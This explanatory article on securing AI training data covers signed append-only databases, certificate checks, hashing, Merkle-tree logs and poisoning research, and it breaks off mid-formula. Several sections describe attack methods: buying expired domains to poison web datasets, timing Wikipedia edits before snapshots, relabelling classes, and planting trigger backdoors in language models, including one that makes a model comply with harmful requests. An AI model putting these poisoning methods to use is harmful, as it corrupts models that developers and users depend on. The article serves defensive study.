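# Append-only signed databases and certificate checks for AI training data

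## The recommended procedure and the terms it uses

Training data may sit in storage for months after it is collected and before a model trains on it. Anyone who can alter the data during that time can change how the model behaves. An append-only signed database lets people add data, but nobody can change or remove existing data without leaving a trace. A cryptographic signature shows who vouches for the contents.

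Six government agencies recommended this kind of store in May 2025, in NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). The recommendation takes up part of one paragraph, under the heading "Secure storage". It comes to four steps:

1. After taking data in, keep it in an append-only, cryptographically signed database "where feasible". The agencies allow that an organisation may need to delete older material that is no longer relevant.
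2. When someone changes a data element for augmentation (making extra training examples by resizing, cropping or flipping existing ones) and the change is a lasting one, store the result as a new entry and document what changed.
3. Verify "the database's certificate" at the moment a training run accesses the database.
4. If the database does not pass, abort the training and audit the whole database to find any modifications.

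The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, wrote the document with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI systems in their daily work: defence contractors, owners of national security systems, US federal civilian agencies, and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's alert *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages much the same groups to apply the guidance, and NSA's press release (2025) adds organisations that are only now bringing AI into their infrastructure. The typical reader is therefore closer to an electricity company training a fault detector on its own sensor readings than to a frontier laboratory, though the four steps do not depend on the size of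 the model.

None of the six agencies appears to have revised the text since. At the end of 2025, the Australian web edition of NSA (2025) still listed 23 May 2025 as its last update. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) cites the 2025 document as NSA's earlier work on AI data and mentions no successor.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026. NSA and the British and New Zealand centres co-sealed the guidance, but CISA and the FBI did not. It refers readers to the May 2025 document for data security. The list of changes for the March revision, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), includes a new section on quarantining and testing AI data but nothing on signed databases or certificate checks. The guidance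 describes methods that would show every change to a dataset since its creation as still "in development", although the same agencies had already told organisations to adopt something close to this in the May 2025 document. They may not have thought of the signed database as something an organisation can buy ready-made.

CISA and the British centre also helped the G7 (2026) write a list of what a "software bill of materials" for AI, an inventory of a system's components, should contain. The list includes cryptographic hash values and the provenance of datasets, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). Such an inventory could hold the values that a training-time check needs, but it does not perform the check.

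### One image and one changed label

In a hypothetical dataset of traffic photographs, one record consists of image file 0417, the label "truck", and metadata such as the date and the camera. The labels are in a spreadsheet, separate from the images. Someone with write access to the spreadsheet changes "truck" to "car".

A hash is a short fixed-length value that a program computes from data. The common function SHA-256 always gives 256 bits, whatever the size of the input, and in practice any change to the input gives a different output. If the team had hashed only the image file, it would learn nothing here, because the image is the same as before. The hash has to cover the label too:

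h = H(identifier ‖ label ‖ H(image))

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. With "truck" in the middle, h might begin 9f3c; with "car", 41d7 (both values are made up). The two values give no hint of what changed or how much. They only differ.

To detect a changed label, the team needs the record's old hash for comparison, so it keeps a manifest, a list of the dataset's records with their hashes. But computing a hash requires no secret, so whoever changed the label can also compute the new hash and write it into the manifest, and the two will match.

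A digital signature solves that problem. The team's data manager uses a private key to compute a signature over the manifest. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that private key and that the manifest has not changed since. The intruder can edit the manifest but cannot produce a valid signature for the edited version. NSA and its partners recommend that the original data be signed and that each person who revises it sign their revision.

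The intruder's one remaining option is to generate a new pair of keys, sign the altered manifest with the new private key, and put the new public key where the training job will fetch it. The signature will then verify. To prevent this, the training job must check that the public key belongs to the data manager. It can do so with a certificate, which is a document that binds a public key to a person, organisation or service and is signed by an authority the job is already configured to trust. The agencies encourage organisations to use trusted certificate authorities for this.

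Now suppose the vehicle in image 0417 really is a car, and an annotator corrects the label. The corrected record is bit for bit identical to the one the intruder would have made, so it has the same hash. We can tell the two cases apart only by the record's history. The old entry should still be there, followed by a new one that gives the annotator's name, the reason for the change and a signature. This history is the record's provenance, the documented origin of data and of every change to it.

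The agencies state that the aim of such a history is that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". A signature alone does not ensure this, because the holder of the signing key can rewrite the history and sign it again. Preventing undetected changes requires an append-only log built on Merkle trees (trees of hashes) and monitored by outside parties.

### What the wording leaves open

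The phrase "the database's certificate" appears once in the document, without a definition, and could mean at least three things. The first is the certificate that a database server usually has for encrypted connections, like a secure website's. Checking it confirms that the training job has reached the right machine, but the check would still pass if an intruder had changed ten thousand labels on that machine. The second is the certificate for the key that signed the dataset. This reading is more plausible, but that certificate can be valid and unexpired even when the signature no longer matches the data. The third is the signature over the contents together with the certificate for its key. Only this reading fits the fourth step, where a failure leads people to look for modified data, and it is the sensible meaning of "certificate check".

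The agencies also do not say how large a failure must be to require an abort. They distinguish only between a "pass" and its opposite. This suits the mathematics in one respect, because one altered label invalidates a signature as completely as a million do. But a check may fail because a certificate expired overnight, a disk fault damaged one file, or an intruder has been at work for months. In every case, the written instruction is to abort the run, whatever it has cost so far.

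The agencies describe the audit as "comprehensive" but do not name anything to compare the database with. This is a serious omission, because a database that has just failed its check is unreliable evidence of its own earlier state. An auditor needs a copy, a manifest or a signature from somewhere the intruder could not reach. The agencies also do not specify who should carry out the audit, when training may resume, or what to do about models already trained on the database.

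The similar terms "certificate" and "certification" also cause confusion. Close to the passage on certificate checks, NSA and its partners recommend that buyers of datasets and models consider requiring a "formal certification" from the provider that its systems are free from known compromised data. They also want the people who compile public datasets to certify, to the best of their ability, that the data contained nothing malicious or inaccurate on the day of publication. Such a certification is a promise whose force depends on the supplier's contract and reputation. A provider that never looked for compromised data can sign the formal certification in good faith, because it covers only known compromised data.

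A certificate check is a computation that anyone with the public key can repeat to test whether the data is still what the data manager signed. It doesn't test whether the data is good. For image 0417, the check tests whether the label "truck" has changed since the data manager signed it. The supplier separately promises that "truck" was correct as far as the supplier knew, and a dataset can satisfy either the promise or the check while failing the other.

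### Bad on arrival, or altered afterwards

The agencies ask organisations that use other people's data to make sure that it is uncompromised when it arrives and that nobody can compromise it afterwards.

Data can be bad on arrival because an annotator was careless, a vendor was dishonest, or an attacker planted material on web pages that dataset builders were going to collect. The defences against this are inspection, testing and the choice of sources. The agencies name two dangers to data after it arrives, insiders and malicious activity on the network, and the signed database defends against these. They ask for a digital signature over the dataset at ingestion to mark the boundary between the two stages.

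A signature made at that moment protects whatever the dataset then contains. If image 0417 came in with the wrong label, the database will preserve that label and every certificate check will pass. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also warns that checksums, hashes and signatures verify data against its source but do not detect modifications made before publication.

In practice, the boundary between "before" and "after" is less clear, because parts of one record can arrive at different times. For example, a company may take its own traffic photos, sign them the same day, and send them to an outside firm for labelling. The labels arrive later, and the signature on the photos does not cover them.

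### Forty-eight labels

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) tests how much a small alteration to training data can do. Dahme trained a small neural network to recognise vehicles by sound, then trained it again with some labels changed. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who is chief technology officer and a partner at Hack VC. The data are about 9,600 clips recorded by microphones at road junctions in Melbourne. They fall into six classes, including roughly 8,100 clips of cars and 260 of trucks.

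Dahme assumed an attacker who can write to some unsigned part of the training pipeline, such as the label file. The attacker relabels randomly chosen training clips of trucks as "car" without changing the sound. Dahme tested three relabeling rates, with three random seeds for each, and measured overall accuracy and the share of unaltered test trucks that the network then classified as cars.

| Share of dataset | Labels changed | Overall accuracy | Test trucks classed as cars (95% interval) |
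|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 0.5% | 48 | 87.6% | 95.7% (88.4–100) |
| 1% | 96 | 87.4% | 94.9% (83.8–100) |
| 2% | 192 | 86.4% | 95.7% (92.0–99.4) |

With 48 labels changed, the network lost nearly all its ability to recognise trucks, but its overall score did not change. In a second attack, Dahme also stamped a small white square on the spectrograms (pictures of the sound) of the relabelled clips, as a hidden trigger. The network called 94.87% of test trucks cars both with and without the square, so changing the labels was enough to cause the errors.

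The reason why the overall score is such a poor alarm is simple arithmetic. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies on each class:

A = Σ π_c · a_c

where π_c is the share of class c in the test data and a_c the accuracy on that class. If an attack lowers the accuracy on one class t, from a_t to a_t′, and leaves the others alone, then A falls by π_t(a_t − a_t′), which can never exceed π_t. Dahme writes the bound as ΔAcc_max ≤ β, with β the class's share of the training data, which comes to the same thing if the test data has the same mix. Trucks are 2.7% of the clips, so a network that misses every truck loses at most 2.7 points. The rarer the class, the smaller the drop that anyone could see.

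Dahme states that the bound holds for any network and any method of attack, which is true as long as the damage stays inside the one class. An attack that also causes errors on buses and trams can lower accuracy by more. The abstract's phrase "provably invisible" is also too strong. A drop of 2.7 points is invisible only if accuracy already varies by about that much between training runs, and the paper doesn't report how much it varies.

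The experiment is small. It covers one compact network and three seeds, and the training data contained only about 182 truck clips, a limit that Dahme acknowledges. The 48 changed labels are 0.5% of the dataset but 26% of the trucks. If the attack's success depends on the share of the class that is changed, an attacker facing 18,000 truck clips would have to change about 4,700 of them. The test set probably had only 39 trucks, since 94.87% equals 37 out of 39. A program that always answered "car" would score about 84.4% on this data, only three points below the trained network.

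At the 2% rate, Dahme reports 192 changed truck labels, but only about 182 truck clips were available for training. Either the count is wrong or some of the labels came from outside the training set. If the attack did change the label of every training truck, the network in that row had no correctly labelled trucks to learn from.

Oddly, the table also shows no loss of accuracy at the 0.5% rate, although sending 95.7% of the trucks to the wrong class should lower accuracy by up to 2.6 points (0.957 × 2.7). Gains on other classes might have offset the loss, or the clean network may already have been bad at classifying trucks, perhaps labelling them as buses, which would leave little accuracy to lose. The paper gives no class-by-class results for the clean network, so a reader cannot tell which explanation is right. The counts give some support to the second. After 48 changes, about 134 correctly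 labelled truck clips remained, nearly three for every false one, and a near-total collapse at that ratio is more plausible if the network had barely learned to recognise trucks in the first place. If so, 95.7% overstates the attack's effect. The bound does not depend on any of this, and it is the better reason to worry about small alterations.

A team can also look at per-class scores as well as overall accuracy. Dahme's table of controls lists them as a way to detect relabelling, and they take almost no extra work. But they are available only after the training run, and they would probably miss an attack on something narrower than a whole class, such as one make of truck.

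Dahme's proposed defence works before training and is close to the agencies' third and fourth steps. A program hashes each clip's identifier and label together with the hashes of its audio and spectrogram files, combines the results into a single value for the dataset, and signs a manifest that contains it. Before loading any data, the training program computes the value again and aborts if it differs. The hash has to include the label because the audio files are identical before and after the attack. The table of controls also lists hashes of the spectrogram files as a way to detect relabelling, which cannot be right where the labels are in a different file. Dahme includes a compromised annotation vendor among the possible attackers. The defence stops training if the vendor changes the 48 labels after the team has signed the manifest, but if the vendor changes them before delivery, the team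 signs the altered labels and the check passes.

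## Checking and signing data on arrival

The database will preserve whatever a team signs, so the team has to deal with bad data before it signs. NSA and its partners ask organisations to verify a dataset "as much as possible" before ingestion and to store nothing suspicious. They do not set out an order of work, but their separate recommendations, with an isolated machine added, fit together like this:

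1. Fetch the files into isolated storage, on a machine that cannot write to the training database and holds no passwords for it.
2. Compute the hash of each file exactly as it arrived and compare it with the hash that the dataset's curator published.
3. Discard every file whose hash differs, and keep a note of its address, both hashes and the date.
4. Open the remaining files, still in isolation, and screen their contents.
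5. Write a manifest of the records that passed, with hashes that cover labels and metadata as well as files.
6. Sign the manifest and move the records into the database.

The team checks a file's hash before opening it because a malformed file can make the program that opens it crash or run an attacker's code. Image decoders, archive unpackers and document readers are vulnerable because they are long programs that act on values inside the file, such as sizes and compression tables. A hash function only reads the bytes in order without interpreting them, so the team can discard a replaced file without parsing it. Opening a file may also change it. Some download tools resize or re-encode images as they save them, and a hash computed after that will not match the curator's.

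Two mistakes can let an altered file pass the hash comparison. If a script checks a file in one request and downloads it in another, the server can send something different the second time, so the team has to hash the copy it keeps. The curator's list of hashes also has to come from somewhere other than the server that holds the files, or whoever replaces a file can replace its hash too.

An organisation that collects its own data has no curator's hash to compare it with, so it must compute the first hash itself. An electricity company, for example, can do this on the sensor or on the first computer that receives the reading. Later hash checks cannot detect changes made before the first hash was computed.

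### Expired domains and scheduled snapshots

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, because hosting the images would cost too much or raise privacy and copyright problems. Each user downloads the images from the original websites. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes what an address returns after the curator has looked at it. An attacker can do this cheaply by buying an expired domain name and serving different images from the old addresses, which keep their original captions in the dataset.

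Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of ten such datasets an attacker could have bought. They looked up every domain in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They checked which expired names a registrar was offering for sale and ranked those by images per dollar. An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of any of the datasets for $1,000, and much more of some. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two lists of several hundred million images, would have cost $60 a year, and in LAION-400M that share is about 40,000 images.

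Even a new dataset can be vulnerable. COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022 after nearly a year of collection, and on that day 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000.

To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset, logged the requests, and answered every one with an error message. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy. The model then misclassified the image they targeted in 60% of cases. They found no sign that anyone had used the attack. The one suspicious domain in the CC3M dataset belonged to a domain speculator who returned an advertisement in place of every image.

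A hash check stops split-view poisoning if the curator computed the hashes before the attacker took over the web address. It does not stop the other attack in the paper, frontrunning poisoning, in which the attacker edits a web page just before a scheduled snapshot. Editors may revert the edit within the hour, but the snapshot keeps it permanently, and any hash computed from the snapshot will match the edited page.

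Wikipedia is the obvious target. At the time of the study, its English edition started a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked through the articles in numerical order for most of a day, at nearly the same speed each time. An attacker could therefore predict when a program would reach article i:

t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev)

Here t_0 is the time the current snapshot starts, which Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, publishes live, and "prev" marks the corresponding times in the previous snapshot. Most predictions were right to within about 30 minutes. An edit made too late misses the snapshot, and one made too early gives editors time to remove it. Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of edit history to estimate how quickly editors revert bad edits, and found that about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. They then estimated the share of malicious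 edits that would end up in the snapshot:

A = (1/N) Σ s_i · (1 − p_i)

where N is the number of articles, s_i is 1 if the edit to article i comes before its snapshot and 0 if not, and p_i is the probability that an editor reverts it in time. With the best choice of timing, A was 0.065. This is the source of the 6.5% that NSA and its partners quote as the share of Wikipedia that attackers could "successfully poison".

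The researchers estimated this figure from records and edited nothing themselves. They say that blocked addresses and limits on the rate of editing would probably keep a real attacker below it, and they picked the best timing with hindsight. But they also assumed only one attempt per article, which could make the estimate too low. They examined 35 other language editions and found that 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and their estimate for the worst was 25.3%.

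The remedy for frontrunning is to require the attacker's edit to go undetected for longer. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, saving the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them (1 − 2.5/24). Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. Editors catch about half of all vandalism within five minutes and about 90% within a day. Because Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, a team that uses the snapshots can do some of this itself by waiting a few days and dropping any edit that editors have since reverted.

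### What has been repaired

After the researchers contacted the curators, six of the datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, began publishing SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the download tool that had made about three-quarters of the requests they logged.

The practice did not become widespread. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version, including Falcon RefinedWeb, have no hashes. Some curators hashed the wrong data. One release of LAION-5B had hashes of each image's address and caption but not of the image itself. Hashes are also useless unless someone checks them. Two older collections of face photographs published image hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection checked them.

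Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the frontrunning problem before the paper came out, but there is no public sign in the later literature that the foundation changed its procedure. In May 2025, the NSA and its partners still described the snapshots as twice-monthly and predictable. Dataset builders still rely on them. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a large collection of openly licensed text, uses the official Wikimedia snapshots of March 2025. It keeps only the latest version of each page, which is the version a frontrunning edit would replace.

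### Honest files that fail the check

An exact hash check fails after any change to a file, including harmless ones. A website may recompress its pictures to save space, crop them for a new layout, or upload them at a higher resolution, and the captions will still fit the pictures.

Carlini and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing the original CC3M images from 2018 with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A team that discarded mismatches would have lost 62% of the images it could still download. If the changes came at a steady rate over the five years, about 18% of the still-unchanged images changed each year.

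Nearly all of those changes must have been innocent. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought about 0.08% of CC3M, or about 2,600 images. Even during such an attack, only about one mismatch in 700 would be malicious, because 1.8 million images had changed for ordinary reasons. A failed hash at download is therefore very weak evidence of poisoning. Discarding all the mismatches would still remove all 2,600 of the attacker's images, but it would also remove 1.8 million good ones.

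The same researchers compared copies of LAION-400M with a more tolerant test, which uses a model to score how similar two images are. The test marked 175 million of roughly 400 million images as modified after only five months. This is hard to reconcile with the CC3M result, where a much stricter test found that 62% of images had changed over five years. Small differences in how the LAION-400M copies were processed may have pushed many unchanged images below the similarity threshold, so the CC3M figure is the better guide.

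The obvious alternative is a perceptual hash, which gives similar values for images that look alike. The two rules of acceptance are:

exact: H(x′) = H(x)

perceptual: d(P(x′), P(x)) ≤ τ

where x is the curator's image, x′ is the downloaded one, P is the perceptual hash, d counts the differing bits, and τ is the largest difference the team will tolerate. COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes, and they would let most re-encoded images through. Unfortunately, they would let an attacker through too. Nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same SHA-256 value, but researchers have shown how to alter images so as to fool perceptual hashes. Carlini and colleagues conclude that switching to them "would not meaningfully prevent" poisoning. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes the same dilemma for LAION-2B: hashes would make poisoning easier to detect, but a dataset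 would lose an image whenever a website re-encoded it.

Perceptual hashes are still useful for sorting the failures. An image that fails the exact test but passes the perceptual one is probably a re-encoded original, and a team that needs it can queue it for review. The team should treat the image as new data from an unknown source, because the curator never saw those bytes. If the image also fails the perceptual test, the caption probably no longer describes it, and there is little reason to keep either. The agencies say curators should likewise download their own lists again periodically and remove or flag anything that has changed.

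Discarding mismatched files is the right default when a team can do without them. The team can lose fewer files by downloading early, because mismatches accumulate between the day the curator computes the hashes and the day the team fetches the files. Once the team has its own signed copy, later changes to the websites don't affect that copy.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

The check doesn't catch poison or other bad content that was in a file before the curator hashed it, so the team signs it with everything else. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) recounts that LAION-5B contained child sexual abuse material and millions of copyrighted images. The original release is no longer available, and researchers now use a filtered subset, according to *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). An unchanged copy of any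 illegal image in the original would have matched a hash taken at publication.

How much this matters depends on how much poison an attacker needs. The largest poisoning experiment on language models is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. It tested whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. With three random seeds per combination, this made 72 models.

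Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present, in this case writing gibberish. The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

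The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked on the larger model even though it had seen over 20 times as much clean text.

Smaller experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the researchers resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, and the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

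Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one may need more examples. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Their number of 250 is best read as what sufficed for one easy attack on models of up to 13 billion parameters. The more important result is that the number stayed flat as the data grew.

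Later work has extended this result rather than repeated it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested small add-on modules for fine-tuning and found that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same family, though it used only one to four runs per setting. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that backdoors planted only in pretraining data could survive later training on clean data in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and that they persisted more strongly in the larger models.

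Not every kind of damage takes a fixed number of corrupt documents. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how a model's ordinary performance declines as the corrupt share ε of its training text grows. The decline Δ followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where C and a depend on the model and the stage of training. An attacker therefore needs to corrupt a noticeable share of a large model's data to make it worse in general, but may need only a few hundred documents to plant one hidden behaviour. The usual quality scores are unlikely to reveal such a small share of corrupt text.

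An attacker also has to get those documents past the dataset builder. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for text posted in public comment sections. They scanned about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies and ran the filters that produced an open training corpus, Dolma 3. The chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the final corpus is the product of three rates:

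0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The factors are the share of pages with comments, the share of those comments that survive plain-text extraction, and the share that then pass the filters. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus has to try to post on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated software. This result comes from a simulation with one set of filters, and real websites may block such software. Still, the filters gave no particular protection against poisoning. They removed most pages with comments because they classified them as poor text, and natural comments survived only slightly more often (7.2%) than poisoned ones (5.5%).

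### Can anyone screen everything?

CPO Magazine's *CISA, NSA, FBI Issue New Guidelines on AI Data Security* objects that screening all ingested data is "not really possible" at the scale of large language models, although it is practical for smaller, single-purpose systems. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) calls pretraining datasets "to some degree unverifiable due to their sheer sizes".

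The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents at an assumed 1,000 tokens each. Someone who reads 10,000 of them at random has about a 1% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned ones. An automatic detector that wrongly flags only one clean document in 1,000 would still flag about 260,000 of them. Even if it also caught all 250 poisoned ones, fewer than one in 1,000 flagged documents would be poisoned. A team could delete everything flagged, since losing 0.1% of its data would hardly matter. But the attacker can compensate by planting more documents. If a filter removes a share r of the poison, the attacker has to plant 250/(1 − r), so a filter that catches 90% raises the requirement to 2,500.

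For a dataset of 10,000 photographs, the same detector would raise about ten false alarms, which one person could review in minutes. Most of the organisations that the guidance addresses have datasets closer to this size, so the objection is weak for them.

NSA and its partners acknowledge that, for large models, it is currently impractical to prescribe exact methods for filtering web-scale data, and they call filtering "a best-effort endeavor". They suggest relying on agreement between sources for data crawled from the open web, which has no curator and no original hash. A developer might accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. This rule would also exclude a lot of rare but genuine material, which may appear on only one site. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources for proper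 checks not to use web-crawled data for now.

Graf and colleagues propose some easier measures: separate the comments from the main text of a page, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of a page from successive crawls to find newly added text. These would make their own attack harder but would do little about accurate text that moderators approve of. *Small edits, large models* (2026) traced the influence on language models of Wikipedia edits by a group that wants better coverage of animal welfare. The edits were factual, followed Wikipedia's rules and survived its normal review. Whether they count as poisoning or as good editing depends on one's view of the editors' aims, and no screening program can settle that.

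### What a supplier can certify

The supplier certification that the agencies recommend covers only "known" compromised data, so it doesn't shift the whole problem from the buyer to the supplier. A supplier of 260 million documents could run every filter it has, miss all 250 poisoned ones, and still sign truthfully. The word "known" also doesn't specify who has to know or when. The supplier's sales department may not know about a problem that outside researchers have published, and the certification doesn't cover a problem discovered the week after delivery. A buyer can close part of this gap with a contract that asks the supplier to list the searches it made, include problems already public on the date of signature, and report any it learns of later.

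| Statement | Can a careful supplier truthfully sign it? | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| We collected these files from these addresses on these dates. | Yes | Address, date and hash for every file |
| The files have not changed since we collected them. | Yes, if it computed hashes on the day of collection | The signed manifest from that day |
| We know of no compromised data in the dataset. | Yes, even if it never looked | The searches it ran, with dates and results |
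| The dataset contains no malicious data. | Hardly ever at web scale | Tests of how much poison its filters catch |

The first two statements are the most useful to a buyer, because the buyer can check them against the files or a second source. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists several forms of such evidence, including file hashes, digital signatures, and CycloneDX's machine-learning bill of materials, a standard format for recording what went into a model.

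For the last statement, the agencies say that curators and model providers should ideally describe their filtering methods and show evidence, such as test results, that they work. One test is to plant harmless imitations of poisoned records in a copy of the raw data, run the supplier's filters, and count how many get through. If none of 300 gets through, the buyer can be about 95% confident that the filters miss no more than 1% of records of that kind (the usual approximation for this limit is 3/n for n planted records). The buyer or a third party should choose the imitations, since a supplier can easily pass a test designed around its own filters. The result applies only to the kinds of poison tested, and a real attacker could use another kind.

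## How an append-only log reveals changed records

After a team has signed its records and moved them into the database, it needs to detect any later changes, including those made by someone who holds the signing key and could sign an altered manifest. An append-only log makes such changes detectable, provided that someone outside the organisation has kept a few bytes from before the change.

### List, chain and tree

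The simplest manifest is a list of hashes with one signature over the whole list, so a reader needs the whole list to check a single record. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so the list for a billion records takes 32 gigabytes. To check whether today's list still contains last month's entries unchanged, readers must compare it with their own saved copy of last month's list.

A hash chain reduces what the reader has to save. Each value in the chain is a hash of the previous value and the next record's hash:

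c_i = H(c_{i−1} ‖ h_i)

where h_i is the hash of record i. The last value depends on every record, so a reader who saves only those 32 bytes can detect a change anywhere in the history. The proofs are long, though. To show that record i is in the chain, the operator has to send c_{i−1} and the hash of every later record, so that the reader can recompute the chain to its end. For a billion records, this comes to 16 gigabytes on average.

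A Merkle tree also summarises everything in one value, but its proofs are short. The operator hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single value remains, which is the root. The exact rules most logs use come from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which anyone can look up the certificates that authorities have issued to websites. The system's subject is a coincidence here, since a data team would log training records instead. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, also known as RFC 9162, note that the mechanism could log "any form of binary data". They define two kinds of hash:

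leaf: L = H(0x00 ‖ d)

node: N = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

Here d is the content of one entry, "left" and "right" are the two hashes below the node, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values 0 and 1. For n entries, the operator splits the list after the first k, where k is the largest power of two smaller than n, computes a root for each part by the same rule, and hashes the two together:

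root(d_0 … d_{n−1}) = H(0x01 ‖ root(d_0 … d_{k−1}) ‖ root(d_k … d_{n−1}))

The number of entries does not have to be a power of two. Seven entries split into four and three, and the three into two and one, so the seventh leaf has no partner and joins the tree one level higher than the others. RFC 9162 replaces RFC 6962 but uses the same tree, and logging software still refers to the earlier version. For example, a Go package documented on pkg.go.dev (2025) takes its two prefix bytes from RFC 6962.

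Without the prefixes, an attacker who is allowed to submit data could hide records inside other records. The input to a node would be two hashes joined into a 64-byte string. The attacker could compute the leaf hashes of two poisoned records, a and b, join them, and submit the resulting 64 bytes as an ordinary document. A reviewer would see a short string of gibberish. Later the attacker could claim that this entry was a node and present a valid proof that a and b had been in the log all along. The prefixes prevent this because the input to a leaf hash always starts with 0 and the input to a node hash always starts with 1. A leaf hash could equal a node hash only if someone found two different inputs with the same SHA-256 value, which is not feasible.

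### Eight records and one changed label

Suppose the log has eight entries, d0 to d7, and that entry d5 is image 0417 from the traffic dataset. The entry consists of the image's identifier, the label "truck" and the hash of the image file. The tree looks like this:

```
                     R
             /               \
         N0-3                 N4-7
        /    \               /    \
     N01      N23         N45      N67
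     / \      / \         / \      / \
   L0   L1  L2   L3     L4   L5  L6   L7
```

If an intruder changes "truck" to "car", L5 changes. N45 changes as well, because L5 is part of its input, and then so do N4-7 and the root R. The other 11 of the 15 hashes stay the same. Anyone who has the old root can see that something in the dataset is different. (Finding which record changed is part of the audit.)

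Now suppose a reader has the signed root and wants to know whether the record in front of them, image 0417 with the label "truck", really belongs to the dataset. The operator sends an inclusion proof of three hashes: L4, N67 and N0-3. The reader works up the tree:

1. L5 = H(0x00 ‖ d5), from the record itself
2. N45 = H(0x01 ‖ L4 ‖ L5)
3. N4-7 = H(0x01 ‖ N45 ‖ N67)
4. R = H(0x01 ‖ N0-3 ‖ N4-7)

If the result equals the signed root, the record is in the tree. The reader never sees the other seven records.

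The operator chooses the three hashes but can't choose ones that make the label "car" pass. The last step has to produce R, and the only known input that produces R is N0-3 followed by N4-7. So the reader's third step must have produced N4-7, and the same reasoning applies at each level down to the leaf, where the only known input that produces L5 is the original record with the label "truck". To pass off any other record, the operator would have to break the hash function.

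### From four entries to eight

A reader needs a consistency proof to check the log's past, because an inclusion proof doesn't cover it. A consistency proof shows that a later tree contains an earlier one unchanged.

Suppose an auditor saved the signed root when the log had four entries. That root was N0-3. The log now has eight entries and the root R. The operator sends one hash, N4-7, and the auditor computes:

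H(0x01 ‖ N0-3 ‖ N4-7)

The auditor uses the saved value for N0-3, not one supplied by the operator. If the result is R, the first four entries have not changed. If someone had changed a label in entry d2, the left half of the new tree would have a different hash, and the operator could not find a value to send that would combine with the auditor's saved root to produce the new root.

Four is a convenient starting point because the first four entries form a complete branch of the larger tree. If the auditor had saved the root at six entries, the operator would have to send N0-3, N45 and N67. The auditor would use the first two to rebuild the saved root and all three to build the new one:

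old root = H(0x01 ‖ N0-3 ‖ N45)

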